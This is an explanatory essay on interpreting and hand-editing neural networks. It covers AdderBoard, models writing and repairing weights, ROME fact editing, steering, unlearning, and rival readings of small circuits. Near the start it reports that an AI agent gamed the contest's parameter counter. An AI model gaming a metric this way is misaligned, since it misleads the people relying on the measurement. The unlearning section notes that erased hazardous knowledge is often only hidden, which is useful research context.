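Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a contest to find the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. It has separate lists for trained and hand-coded networks. The contest grew out of an experiment in which two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, trained adders with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. Later trained entries were far smaller, and the hand-coded ones were smaller still. *TinyAdder* is a hand-written transformer with two layers and 36 parameters. *Infinity Machine* (October 2026) reported that an AI agent had designed a five-parameter adder in eight minutes for $1.05, and that the adder got all 10,010 test sums right.

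| Adder | Where the weights came from | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's first entry | Training | 6,080 |
| Codex's first entry | Training | 1,644 |
| A later trained entry | Training | 57 |
| *TinyAdder* | Written by hand | 36 |
| *Infinity Machine* | Designed by an AI agent | 5 |

The five-parameter adder has a single attention layer and gets its carries from the digits it has already written. A network that writes the sum from right to left can add the previous pair of digits and subtract the digit it wrote for them. The result is 9 or 10 if that pair produced a carry, and 0 or −1 if it didn't. A sigmoid unit can easily separate these two cases. For 7 + 6 with nothing carried in, the network writes 3, and 13 − 3 = 10, so there was a carry.

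The parameter counts make these networks look smaller than they are. *TinyAdder* counts a value once even when that value appears in many places, and it doesn't count connections that copy a number unchanged. The agent in *Infinity Machine* gamed the parameter counter in its next session. The counts therefore measure how concisely the weights can be specified more than how much arithmetic the network does.

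Papailiopoulos describes a hand-coded entry as a "constructive proof" that the architecture can represent addition, whether or not training would find those weights. This does not show how the adder with 1,644 parameters works. That network might handle carries the same way or differently, and we would have to read its weights to find out.

### Networks written by language models

Language models can now set the weights of larger networks. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the weights of small game-playing networks without any training. Maier (2026) reports in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra's network for the game Breakout scored 517.4 points on average, while a network that the researchers had trained for 500 million steps scored 25.3. Astra also wrote networks for two other games, and one did slightly worse than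 the trained network while the other did much worse.

Maier fairly objects that this doesn't show an understanding of trained weights. Astra designed a program that calculates where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, then translated it into weights, much as *Tracr* would. Maier also makes the fair point that nobody compared the networks with the same program written as ordinary code.

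In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a similar task with stricter rules. Claude had to write code that set all 5,994 weights of a network for recognising handwritten digits, without fitting or searching. It had 50 attempts, and after each one it saw how often the network had confused one digit with another on 10,000 training images. Three runs ended with 88.3%, 91.2% and 91.3% accuracy on new images, about what ordinary training reaches after 50 steps.

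Claude began the best run with line detectors and hand-drawn templates for the digits, which gave 71%. In all three runs it scored digits by log-odds, so it set weights as strengths of evidence. It also spent many attempts measuring its detectors on the training images, and then rebuilt the final layer from these measurements, much as the builders of the room network calculated weights from people's descriptions. Weights calculated from data have a known meaning, but the data determine their values.

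### Rewriting one fact

Editing a trained network is a different problem, because nearly all of its behaviour has to stay the same. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) for changing a single fact. It can make a model continue as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, for example. ROME treats the output matrix W of an MLP layer as a memory. The activations of the layer's neurons at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" are a key k\*, and what the layer adds to the residual stream, Wk\*, is the value stored under that key. To store a new value v\*, ROME changes the matrix to

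W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The first bracket is the difference between the new value and the old one. The rest determines how much of this difference is added to the output for each key. For k\* the factor is 1, so the output is exactly v\*. C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, and it directs the change away from common keys.

Suppose the matrix again has rows (4, −2) and (1, 3), k\* is (1, 1), and v\* is (5, 4). The old value is (2, 4), so the difference is (3, 0). Suppose also that the first number in a key has an average square of 9, the second has an average square of 1, and the two are uncorrelated.

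| Key | Original output | Edited, ignoring C | Edited with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 4) | (5, 4) | (5, 4) |
| (1, 0) | (4, 1) | (5.5, 1) | (4.3, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (−2, 3) | (−0.5, 3) | (0.7, 3) |

Both edits store the new value. The edit that uses C changes the output for the key (0, 1) more, but it changes the output for ordinary keys less on average, because the first number in a key is usually larger than the second. The average squared change on ordinary keys is 8.1, compared with 22.5 for the edit that ignores C.

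ROME finds v\* by using gradient descent to search for a vector that makes the model answer "Rome", not by reading it off the network. The choice of layer did come from a kind of reading, called causal tracing. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's tokens so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the activations in one place at a time to see where this brought the answer back. Restoring the activations of MLP layers in the middle of the model, at the subject's last token, had a large effect.

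Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing can identify the best layer to edit. If a fact is stored in the layer where restoring activations has the largest effect, an edit should work best there. In GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, they found almost no relation between the tracing effect at a layer and the success of edits there. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing gave no sign of the fact. The choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did. In one of several variants of the editing task, tracing helped predict success, but only slightly.

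This makes sense if an edit overrides a fact instead of replacing it. Suppose that several paths through the model together give "Paris" a score of 8. An edit that adds 12 to the score of "Rome" will change the answer, whichever layer it is made in, and leave every path to "Paris" in place. Shone and Dunlap's finding that models recall facts through several paths fits this explanation. A successful ROME edit therefore shows that one can insert an answer at a certain place, but not that the old answer was stored there.

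### Making every emoticon look surprised

Bushnaq and colleagues tried an edit that depends more on interpreting the network. They wanted their four-layer language model to predict "o" after the colon in every emoticon, making a surprised face. Most colons have nothing to do with emoticons, so the edit had to act only where the model had recognised an emoticon.

In the output matrix of the third MLP layer, they found six subcomponents that are active on the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all elsewhere, even on the same character. They chose one of the six. It reads from a direction V and writes to a direction U. They kept V and replaced U:

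W′ = W − (U + αu/‖u‖)Vᵀ

Here u is the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of "o", ‖u‖ is its length, and α sets the strength of the edit. The formula removes the old subcomponent, UVᵀ, and adds one that writes along −u. The minus sign is needed because this subcomponent reads a negative amount when an emoticon begins. If it reads −2 and α is 3, the layer adds −2 × −3 = 6 units along u.

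Bushnaq and colleagues measured side effects as the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. They computed it over the 20 tokens on either side of a token where the subcomponent matters, and over all the tokens in a broad sample of text where it does not matter. For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank additions to the same matrix. They trained these to predict "o" in the right places, with a penalty for changing the predictions around it.

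| | Side effects on nearby tokens | Side effects on text in general |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on 10 examples | Better than the hand edit | Not better |
| Adapter trained on 947 examples | Better than the hand edit | Better than the hand edit |

Ten examples were thus enough for the adapters to beat the hand edit on the kind of text they had trained on, and 947 were enough to beat it everywhere. Bushnaq and colleagues also admit that the example is "cherry picked", because they chose emoticons after seeing that a few of the model's subcomponents seemed to handle nothing else. But this was the first technique they tried. The model's last layer, which comes after the edit, may also turn the added vector into something unintended, and a better choice of vector could avoid this. They suggest that hand edits could be useful where labelled examples are hard to get. The adapters also relied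 on the decomposition, since the subcomponent was used to select their training examples.

The edit tests only half of the interpretation. It confirms that V detects emoticons, since the change took effect on emoticons and mostly not elsewhere. But it discards U, so it would have worked just as well if Bushnaq and colleagues had been wrong about what the subcomponent originally wrote. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested both halves when they swapped "np" and "pd", because the exchanged write directions stayed in use. They had also picked their two pairs of subcomponents in advance and tried no others.

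### A repair that amounts to steering

The edit that attracted the most attention in 2026 was to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model that often repeats the same lines until it runs out of tokens. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make the model better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, which raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 7.9% to 48.1% and cut the share of answers that reached the token limit from 93% to 33%. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that the work took 80 runs of Python code and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting during an outage.

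Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the edit from Astra's logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with one productive and one repetitive version of the same reasoning. It ran the model on them and subtracted the average activation vector for the productive texts from the average for the repetitive ones. The result, scaled to a length of 1, is a direction u for looping. Astra then changed neurons' output vectors w in two layers:

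w′ = w − α(u · w)u

The product u · w is how much of the looping direction a neuron writes. If it is 0.5, then with α = 1 the edited neuron writes none of it. With α = 6 it writes 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, so the neuron now pushes the model away from looping. Astra tried several versions on practice problems:

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | About 9% |
| All neurons in both layers, α = 1 | 33% |
| All neurons in both layers, α = 3 | 48% |
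| A random direction instead of u | 12.5% |
| 64 neurons in each layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The result for the random direction shows that u is related to looping, but it is less clear that the 128 chosen neurons are. Barry used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to choose neurons that push looping text away from u and leave productive text alone. In Barry's tests, changing eight neurons per layer worked as well as Astra's edit, scoring 51.7% on MATH-500 compared with 50.9%. Since such different sets of neurons work equally well, success with one set can't show that looping is located there.

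*A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that Astra's edit is a special case of activation steering, the practice of adding a vector to a model's activations as it runs. At each token, the edited weights add a multiple of u that depends on the current activations. Astra found u by running the model, not by reading its weights. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) points out that the only networks on which Astra worked from raw numbers alone had 17,000 to 172,000 weights.

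The edit removed an obstacle but added no new mathematical ability. Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M in the same way, but that model rarely loops, and Maier reports that its score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

### Steering with a neuron's output vector

Researchers usually find steering vectors by training or by comparing sets of examples, as Astra did. But they can also add a neuron's output vector to the stream even when the neuron is inactive. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they write, and found that the neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as vectors from trained methods. This supports their readings of the neurons, because they used those readings to choose the vectors instead of trying out vectors until one worked.

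Steering with neurons that nobody has read first is harder to interpret. The website *Neuron Persona Library* records what happened when its makers pushed each of the 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?". They changed the stream h to

h ± αr · w/‖w‖

where w is the neuron's output vector, r is the typical length of the stream at that layer, and α is between 0.5 and 1.25. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron pushed up, it answered that it was a smallpox virus. It would be rash to conclude that this neuron stands for smallpox. At the highest setting, the added vector is longer than the stream itself, and the experiment used a single prompt.

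A steering vector can have completely different effects at different strengths. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task when used alone but towards an unrelated task when used together.

The same direction can promote a word at one strength and suppress it at another. Suppose a vector of strength s feeds two later neurons, whose activations are s − 1 and s − 2, or zero if these are negative. The first neuron adds its activation to the word's score, and the second subtracts three times its own. At a strength of 2, the activations are 1 and 0, so the score rises by 1. At a strength of 4, they are 3 and 2, so the score changes by 3 − 6 = −3. We therefore can't give the direction a meaning without saying how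 far to move along it.

Hewitt optimised his vectors to behave like this, so directions found in ordinary use may be more stable. Still, his vectors show that successful steering is not enough to establish what a direction means. A claim about its meaning has to hold at several strengths, including those that occur without steering.

### Knowledge that survives unlearning

Unlearning methods aim to remove a meaning instead of adding one. They change a model's weights so that it loses dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and keeps the rest. The usual test is a set of multiple-choice questions. With four options, a model's score can fall to the 25% expected from guessing either because the knowledge is gone or because something keeps it from reaching the output.

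Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of publicly available models before and after unlearning. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the hazardous knowledge rather than remove it, just as a model can answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and still contain everything it needs to answer "Paris". Unlearning that carries over to new questions seems to work like a backdoor, a trigger that makes a model switch to different behaviour.

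Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, note that people can often recover supposedly erased knowledge with specially written prompts or a little further training. They suspect this is partly because existing unlearning methods overlook the embedding layer, which holds the vectors for the input tokens. If the vector for a dangerous chemical still points towards its uses, later layers can quickly relearn the connection. Their method, EMBER, edits these vectors and can be combined with other unlearning methods.

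Reading what a model's features mean can help in choosing what to remove. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) splits the vectors in MLP layers into interpretable features, finds those related to a concept and removes them from the weights. It was only modestly better than leading methods at lowering a model's accuracy on the concept, which fell to 7.7% in the best case. Its gains were larger in sparing other knowledge (up to 31%) and in resisting recovery of the concept (up to 38%). We would expect this pattern if the features' labels are roughly accurate, because almost any damage can make a model fail a test, but an editor needs to know what the parts do to spare the right ones.

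### Guiding training instead of writing weights

People can also set a behaviour without knowing what the weights mean. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes training one copy of a model to show a trait, such as flattering the user, and another copy to show the opposite. Subtracting the second copy's weights from the first's gives a direction in the space of weights, and subtracting a multiple of that direction from the original model's weights can make the model flatter less. For example, if a weight is 2.3 in the flattering copy and 1.9 in the other, the difference is 0.4, so one subtracts a multiple of 0.4 from that weight in the original model. The effect often carried over to new kinds of question better than the effect of activation steering did.

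Goodfire, the company where Bushnaq, Cammarata and Tigges did much of the work on reading networks, wants to use interpretability to see what a model is about to learn from each training example, and to choose which of those things training should keep. It does not plan to write networks by hand, an idea that *Intentionally designing the future of AI* calls a "common misconception" about the company's aims. In its illustration, a model trains on solutions to mathematics problems written in the voice of a pirate. By default the model gets better at mathematics and also starts to talk like a pirate, but someone who could tell these two changes apart could keep only the improvement in mathematics.

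According to Goodfire, the obvious method of deleting the direction for pirate speech from every update to the weights eventually fails, because training on the examples still rewards pirate speech and the model learns another way to express it. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this problem by not working against what the model learns from the data. The failure also matters for interpretability, because if a model can represent a concept along a new direction once the old one is blocked, then the old direction was only one possible way to represent it.

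### When a change tests a reading

A successful change is better evidence for a reading if it took few attempts. By this measure, Astra's most convincing repair was to a small trained network with 172,000 weights. The network had to back a car up before jumping over an obstacle, and it failed in all 256 trials. Astra saw the weights and a recording of one failure, had no tools, and changed 3.5% of the weights in a single attempt. The network then succeeded in all 1,024 test trials. A lucky guess could hardly have done this, so Astra must have worked out something about how those weights control the car. But with Qwen, Astra tested one version after another, and a search like that can succeed even if the searcher has little idea why the final version works.

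Astra did not show the same skill with a language model. It failed in all four attempts to tell from the weights alone which version of Gemma 3 270M had learned to flatter users. When it could also see attention patterns on texts it chose, it succeeded in all three attempts, but guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one. Suppose someone removes the part of a model thought to complete "import numpy as", and the model still writes "np". The interpretation of that part may be wrong, or it may be right and a second part may do the same job. To find out which, the editor has to remove other candidates too, and check whether the completion disappears only when the first part and another are both gone.

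## Whether there is one right reading

Two people can each explain all of a network's outputs, support their explanations with experiments, and still disagree about what its parts mean. Sometimes they only use different labels for the same thing. In other cases they give incompatible accounts of how the network reaches its answer, and none of their tests shows who is right.

### Changing the weights but not the function

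We can change a network's weights without changing anything it computes. Take a ReLU unit with an input weight of 2, a bias of −4 and an output weight of 3. If its input is 5, its sum is 6, and it adds 18 to the next unit's sum. Now multiply the input weight and bias by 10 and divide the output weight by 10, which gives 20, −40 and 0.3. The unit's sum is now 60, and it still adds 18. The same trick works for every input and every positive factor, because multiplying a ReLU unit's sum by a positive number multiplies its activation by the same number. (It doesn't work for a sigmoid unit, whose activation doesn't double when its sum does.)

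Reordering a layer's hidden units along with their connections, as in the colour-naming networks, doesn't change the function either. A layer of 10 units has 3,628,800 possible orders.

It follows that a single weight of 2 has no meaning apart from the rest of the network. The same is true of a unit's place in its layer and of the size of its activation, which was 6 in one version and 60 in the other. But in both versions the unit turns on when its input exceeds 2, since 4/2 = 40/20, and each further increase of 1 in the input adds 6 to the next sum, since 2 × 3 = 20 × 0.3. These quantities may mean something, but staying the same in both versions doesn't prove that they do. Interference weights also stay the same, and they are only side effects of overlapping features.

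Reordering and rescaling do little to undermine the idea that there is one right reading. Descriptions of two versions of this unit conflict no more than measurements of the same road in miles and kilometres.

### Maps that let any network mean anything

A more serious problem comes from the interpretation map, which the semantic-encoding framework uses to assign meaning to the states a network settles into. If a network always settles into the same state, we could map that state to the interpretations in which penguins don't fly, or to those in which a country's tax laws hold, and the network would "encode" either one. d'Avila Garcez and Odense point out that without limits on the map, the same network encodes every set of rules in every logic, so the claim that it encodes any particular set is meaningless.

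Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare this to an argument by the philosopher John Searle, who said that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar if we may match the wall's states to the program's however we like. They also cite a similar argument by Hilary Putnam, who matched the states of any physical system to those of any automaton, an abstract machine that moves from state to state. Both arguments challenge the idea that we can explain the mind by saying the brain carries out a computation.

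The usual reply is to restrict which maps from physical states to computational states count. Some philosophers require the physical states to carry information about the outside world, and others require the computation to benefit the organism. David Chalmers replied to Putnam that, to implement a computation, a system must also be such that it would go through the right steps from states it never enters, and separate parts of the computation must correspond to separate parts of the system. For neural networks, Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that small changes in a network's state should correspond to small changes in its interpretation, but they acknowledge that nobody has general criteria for which maps are acceptable.

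### When the map does the work

Researchers can test a requirement like Chalmers's on a neural network because they can put the network into states that it wouldn't reach by itself. A theory called causal abstraction includes one such test. Suppose a network receives two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A candidate algorithm checks each pair for a match and compares the two results.

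We give the network a left pair that matches and a right pair that doesn't, so the correct answer is "no". We then replace the part of the activations thought to hold the result for the left pair with the same part from an input whose left pair doesn't match. The algorithm would now find that neither pair matches and answer "yes". If the network does too, it has passed one trial. We can also use an invertible map to turn the layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers, replace some of those, and then reverse the map, so the part doesn't have to be a set of neurons.

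Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, this test can't distinguish between algorithms for a task. Under their assumptions, every such algorithm passes on any network that performs the task. The assumptions include that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that each layer has some activations that lead to each possible answer. Roughly speaking, a complex enough map can carry out the algorithm itself, however the network works. It identifies the input from the activations, calculates what the algorithm would do with it, and picks activations that produce the algorithm's answer.

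This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second and answers with the other name. With non-linear maps, it fitted Pythia language models perfectly even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. As with the feature labels that scored well on random transformers, the perfect fit didn't show that the network had learned anything.

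Sutter and colleagues also found two signs that may help tell good maps from bad ones. A map had low accuracy when they tested it on names that were not in its training data. In a model with 410 million parameters, linear maps fitted well only late in the model's training, roughly as its own performance improved, while an eight-layer non-linear map fitted at every stage. This suggests that the linear maps found something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they cannot justify it formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

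### 45,543 readings of one small network

Rival readings also occur when the maps are simple. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "one or the other but not both". They then searched the network exhaustively in two ways.

In one search, the researchers tested every circuit they could make by deleting units and connections, and kept those that still gave all the right answers. They then read each unit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", in every way consistent with the gates feeding into it. In the other search, they started with two algorithms for the task and looked for groups of units that passed every intervention test.

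| What they found | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that perform the task perfectly | 85 |
| Average number of readings per circuit | 535.8 |
| Total readings of these circuits | 45,543 |
| Ways to fit the two algorithms to the network | 159 |

Even after readings that only swap true and false are excluded, most of the remaining ones contradict each other. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had only one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

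A hand-built network can show where some of these rival readings come from. It has two inputs, x and y, and four ReLU hidden units, h₁ to h₄. Its output is 0.5h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄, and anything above 0.25 counts as true.

| x | y | ReLU(x + y) | ReLU(x + y − 1) | ReLU(x − y) | ReLU(y − x) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
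| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the two units on the right changes the outputs to 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are still correct, and leaves a circuit that computes "either, but not both". Deleting the two on the left instead gives the same outputs, but leaves a circuit that computes "x without y, or y without x". Each circuit is a perfect explanation by the standard of Méloux and colleagues. But the whole network contains both, so we can say without contradiction that it solves the problem in two ways at once.

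Competing readings can also arise from where the line between true and false is drawn. The unit ReLU(x + y) has activations 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four combinations of false (0) and true (1) inputs. If everything above 0.5 counts as true, the unit is an "or" gate, and if only values above 1.5 count, it is an "and" gate. Méloux and colleagues accept either reading if the later units have readings that fit. But the unit counts how many inputs are true, and the two readings conflict only because they reduce that count to true or false. Some of the 45,543 readings may therefore be partial or crude descriptions of the same mechanism, though it is unclear how many.

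### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, examined whether different circuits in language models are really rival explanations. They studied how five Pythia models copy a sequence, such as continuing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They used tokens of different frequencies to make five kinds of input, and extracted three circuits for each kind in each model, 75 in all.

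The circuits had different connections, sometimes even when the kind of input was the same. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most kinds of input were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues could also swap activations between inputs with rare and common tokens. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the tests found separate mechanisms in those models.

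The search can therefore produce rival circuits, because it has to choose between connections that do the same job. However, Makou and colleagues did not look for differences at individual token positions or within components, so the models could still handle rare and common tokens differently there.

### What might fix a meaning

People who agree on the mechanism could still disagree about what its parts stand for. Philosophers have proposed that a part's meaning depends on what triggers it, what it causes, or what evolution or training selected it for.

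Suppose a language model trained mostly on winter weather reports has a neuron that is active whenever a minus sign comes before a number, and that makes words for snow and ice more likely. Training strengthened the neuron because minus signs usually appeared in reports of freezing weather, where such words are common. The model now also processes bank statements, where "−5" means a debt. The table shows whether the neuron would be right or wrong under three readings of its activity.

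| Text | Active? | Trigger: "minus sign before a number" | Effect: "snow or ice comes next" | Selection: "freezing weather" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "−5, snow" | Yes | Right | Right | Right |
| "−5, dry" | Yes | Right | Wrong | Right |
| "−5" on a bank statement | Yes | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| "Five below zero, snow" | No | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

If a neuron means whatever activates it, it can never be wrong. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues more generally that correlation alone does not explain how meaningful states can be correct or incorrect. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses a form of this objection that Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. If both cold weather and debts activate a neuron, then it means "cold weather or debts", so activating for a debt is not a mistake. Fodor also pointed out that causes form a chain. The cold affects a thermometer,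 someone types a minus sign, and the sign becomes a vector, but we can't tell from causation alone which of these the neuron stands for.

A neuron's effects are also not enough to determine what it stands for. A neuron for ice hockey might have the same output vector as our neuron, but we would hesitate to say that the two stand for the same thing. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), philosophers widely doubt that either triggers or effects are enough alone, and theories increasingly combine them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests that a part gets its meaning from its role in a good causal model of the system, provided that the inputs and outputs already have meanings. But Sutter and colleagues' proof shows that this works only if we limit how the model can be matched to the network.

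Selection explains why the neuron is wrong about bank statements. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes how this idea could apply to language models, where the function of a set of weights would be its role in reducing the loss during training. It also mentions toads, which evolved perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Such a state could mean "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing", and evolution would have favoured it under any of these descriptions if the three usually occurred together. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports Fodor's complaint that functions leave meaning indeterminate in this way. Our neuron has the same problem, because minus signs, freezing weather and words for snow occurred together in its training.

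Another objection concerns Swampman, an imaginary exact copy of a person who came into existence by chance. Suppose, similarly, that someone typed in random numbers and happened to reproduce our model's weights. The copy would behave exactly like the original, but its neuron would have no history of selection and so, on this view, no meaning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* notes that Nicholas Shea accepts part of this conclusion, agreeing that Swampman would not have settled contents immediately.

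Shea combined all three ideas in his theory of clusters. He holds that a cluster stands for the property that its training samples share, that distinguishes them from the samples in other clusters, and that is relevant to the output, either as a cause or as part of what makes the output correct. For our neuron, this theory probably favours "freezing weather" over "minus sign", because cold helps to cause snow and minus signs don't. Shea also excludes artificial properties such as "red or blue or green or yellow" for a cluster that contains only red samples. He admits that this relies on a distinction between natural and artificial properties, which his theory doesn't explain.

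### Tests that narrow the field

Trivial maps are easiest to expose with new inputs. A map that lists a meaning for each state gives no meaning for a state missing from the list, and Sutter and colleagues' maps failed on new names. New inputs can also expose a more ordinary mistake. Shea recounts how a network was trained to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. All the tank photographs had been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, so the network learned to respond to the light and failed on a new batch. The readings "tank" and "morning light" had fitted the first batch equally well. But the network that Méloux and colleagues searched had only four possible inputs, apart from small amounts of noise, so they had few ways to tell its readings apart with new inputs.

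The result of an intervention can depend on the kind of change. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), Yavuz selected 12 neurons that affected how a small language model answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also changed almost nothing, because the neurons were about equally active on every question. Setting them to zero had removed a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and Yavuz found no evidence that this signal carried information about a particular city. The zeroing test alone could have suggested that the neurons store knowledge about capitals.

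Yavuz also used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar" and whose intermediate step is "Simba". In 28 of 32 cases across three models, copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the intermediate step made the model prefer that step, such as "Simba", as its answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the preference. Someone who had found only one of them might have thought it was the only place where the model represented Simba. These alternatives were more common when the model had given its original answer with less confidence.

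Simplicity favours a rule like "above 0.5 is true" over a lookup table, which needs a separate entry for every state. But nobody knows how much accuracy is worth giving up for a simpler map. Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject a completely different explanation because it involves one more unit, and simplicity did not single out one reading in their experiments. How simple a reading is also depends on the vocabulary used to state it, as the MONK's problems showed.

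When networks trained from different random starts develop similar features, as Bricken and colleagues' transformers did, those features probably reflect the task or the data rather than the starting weights. But a reading that holds for only one network can still be correct. The hidden units of the small Boltzmann machine, for example, could mean different things in different runs.

### Several useful readings or one true one

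Pragmatists don't think we need to choose a single reading. As Méloux and colleagues describe this position, an explanation only has to meet a practical goal, such as predicting or controlling the network. In the weather example, someone monitoring the model needs to know what triggers the neuron, someone editing the model needs to know the neuron's effect, and someone correcting the training data needs to know why training strengthened the neuron. Méloux and colleagues also mention a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

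Realists think there is a mechanism to find and that a reading is right only if it describes that mechanism. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a similar belief as the guiding assumption of much research on trained networks. A realist can accept all three descriptions of the weather neuron, because they answer different questions. But if two answers to the same question conflict, at least one is wrong, even if both have been useful so far. The tank reading, for example, would have seemed useful until the second batch of photographs arrived.

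Shea offers a further argument for realism. When a trained network correctly classifies samples it has never seen, the new samples usually fall into the same clusters as the old ones. This would be an extraordinary coincidence unless the clusters tracked some property that old and new samples share. The argument gives good reason to think the network responds to something real, but it doesn't show that there is only one correct way to describe that property. For example, the same success could be explained by saying that a cluster tracks "freezing weather" or that it tracks "temperature below zero".

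The realist therefore has the stronger case about mechanisms, where readings often disagree about what would happen if someone changed a particular part. But people can agree on everything the weather neuron does, and on its whole history, and still call it different things, so the pragmatist has the better argument about names.

### An experiment that could decide it

Researchers could best test whether mechanisms have a single right reading on a network that is small enough to search exhaustively but has enough inputs to hold some back. They could list every reading that fits the other inputs and discard those that fail on the held-back ones. They could then replace activations with values from other inputs, and discard every reading that predicts the wrong result or needs a complicated map between its variables and the activations. They would count readings that differ only in order, scale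 or labels as one, and do the same for partial readings that fit together into a single account. As a check, they could include networks compiled from known programs, where the original program should be among the remaining readings.

If only one reading usually remained, the realist would be right about networks of this kind. The pragmatist would be right if several remained that described different intermediate steps but made the same predictions for every input and intervention, because no further experiment on the network could decide between them.

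Existing results don't show which outcome to expect. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute from one to four functions at once, the networks with more functions had fewer readings, perhaps because each unit had to serve more purposes. But the number of readings rose steeply with the size of the network, and language models have far more tasks and far more neurons than these networks did.
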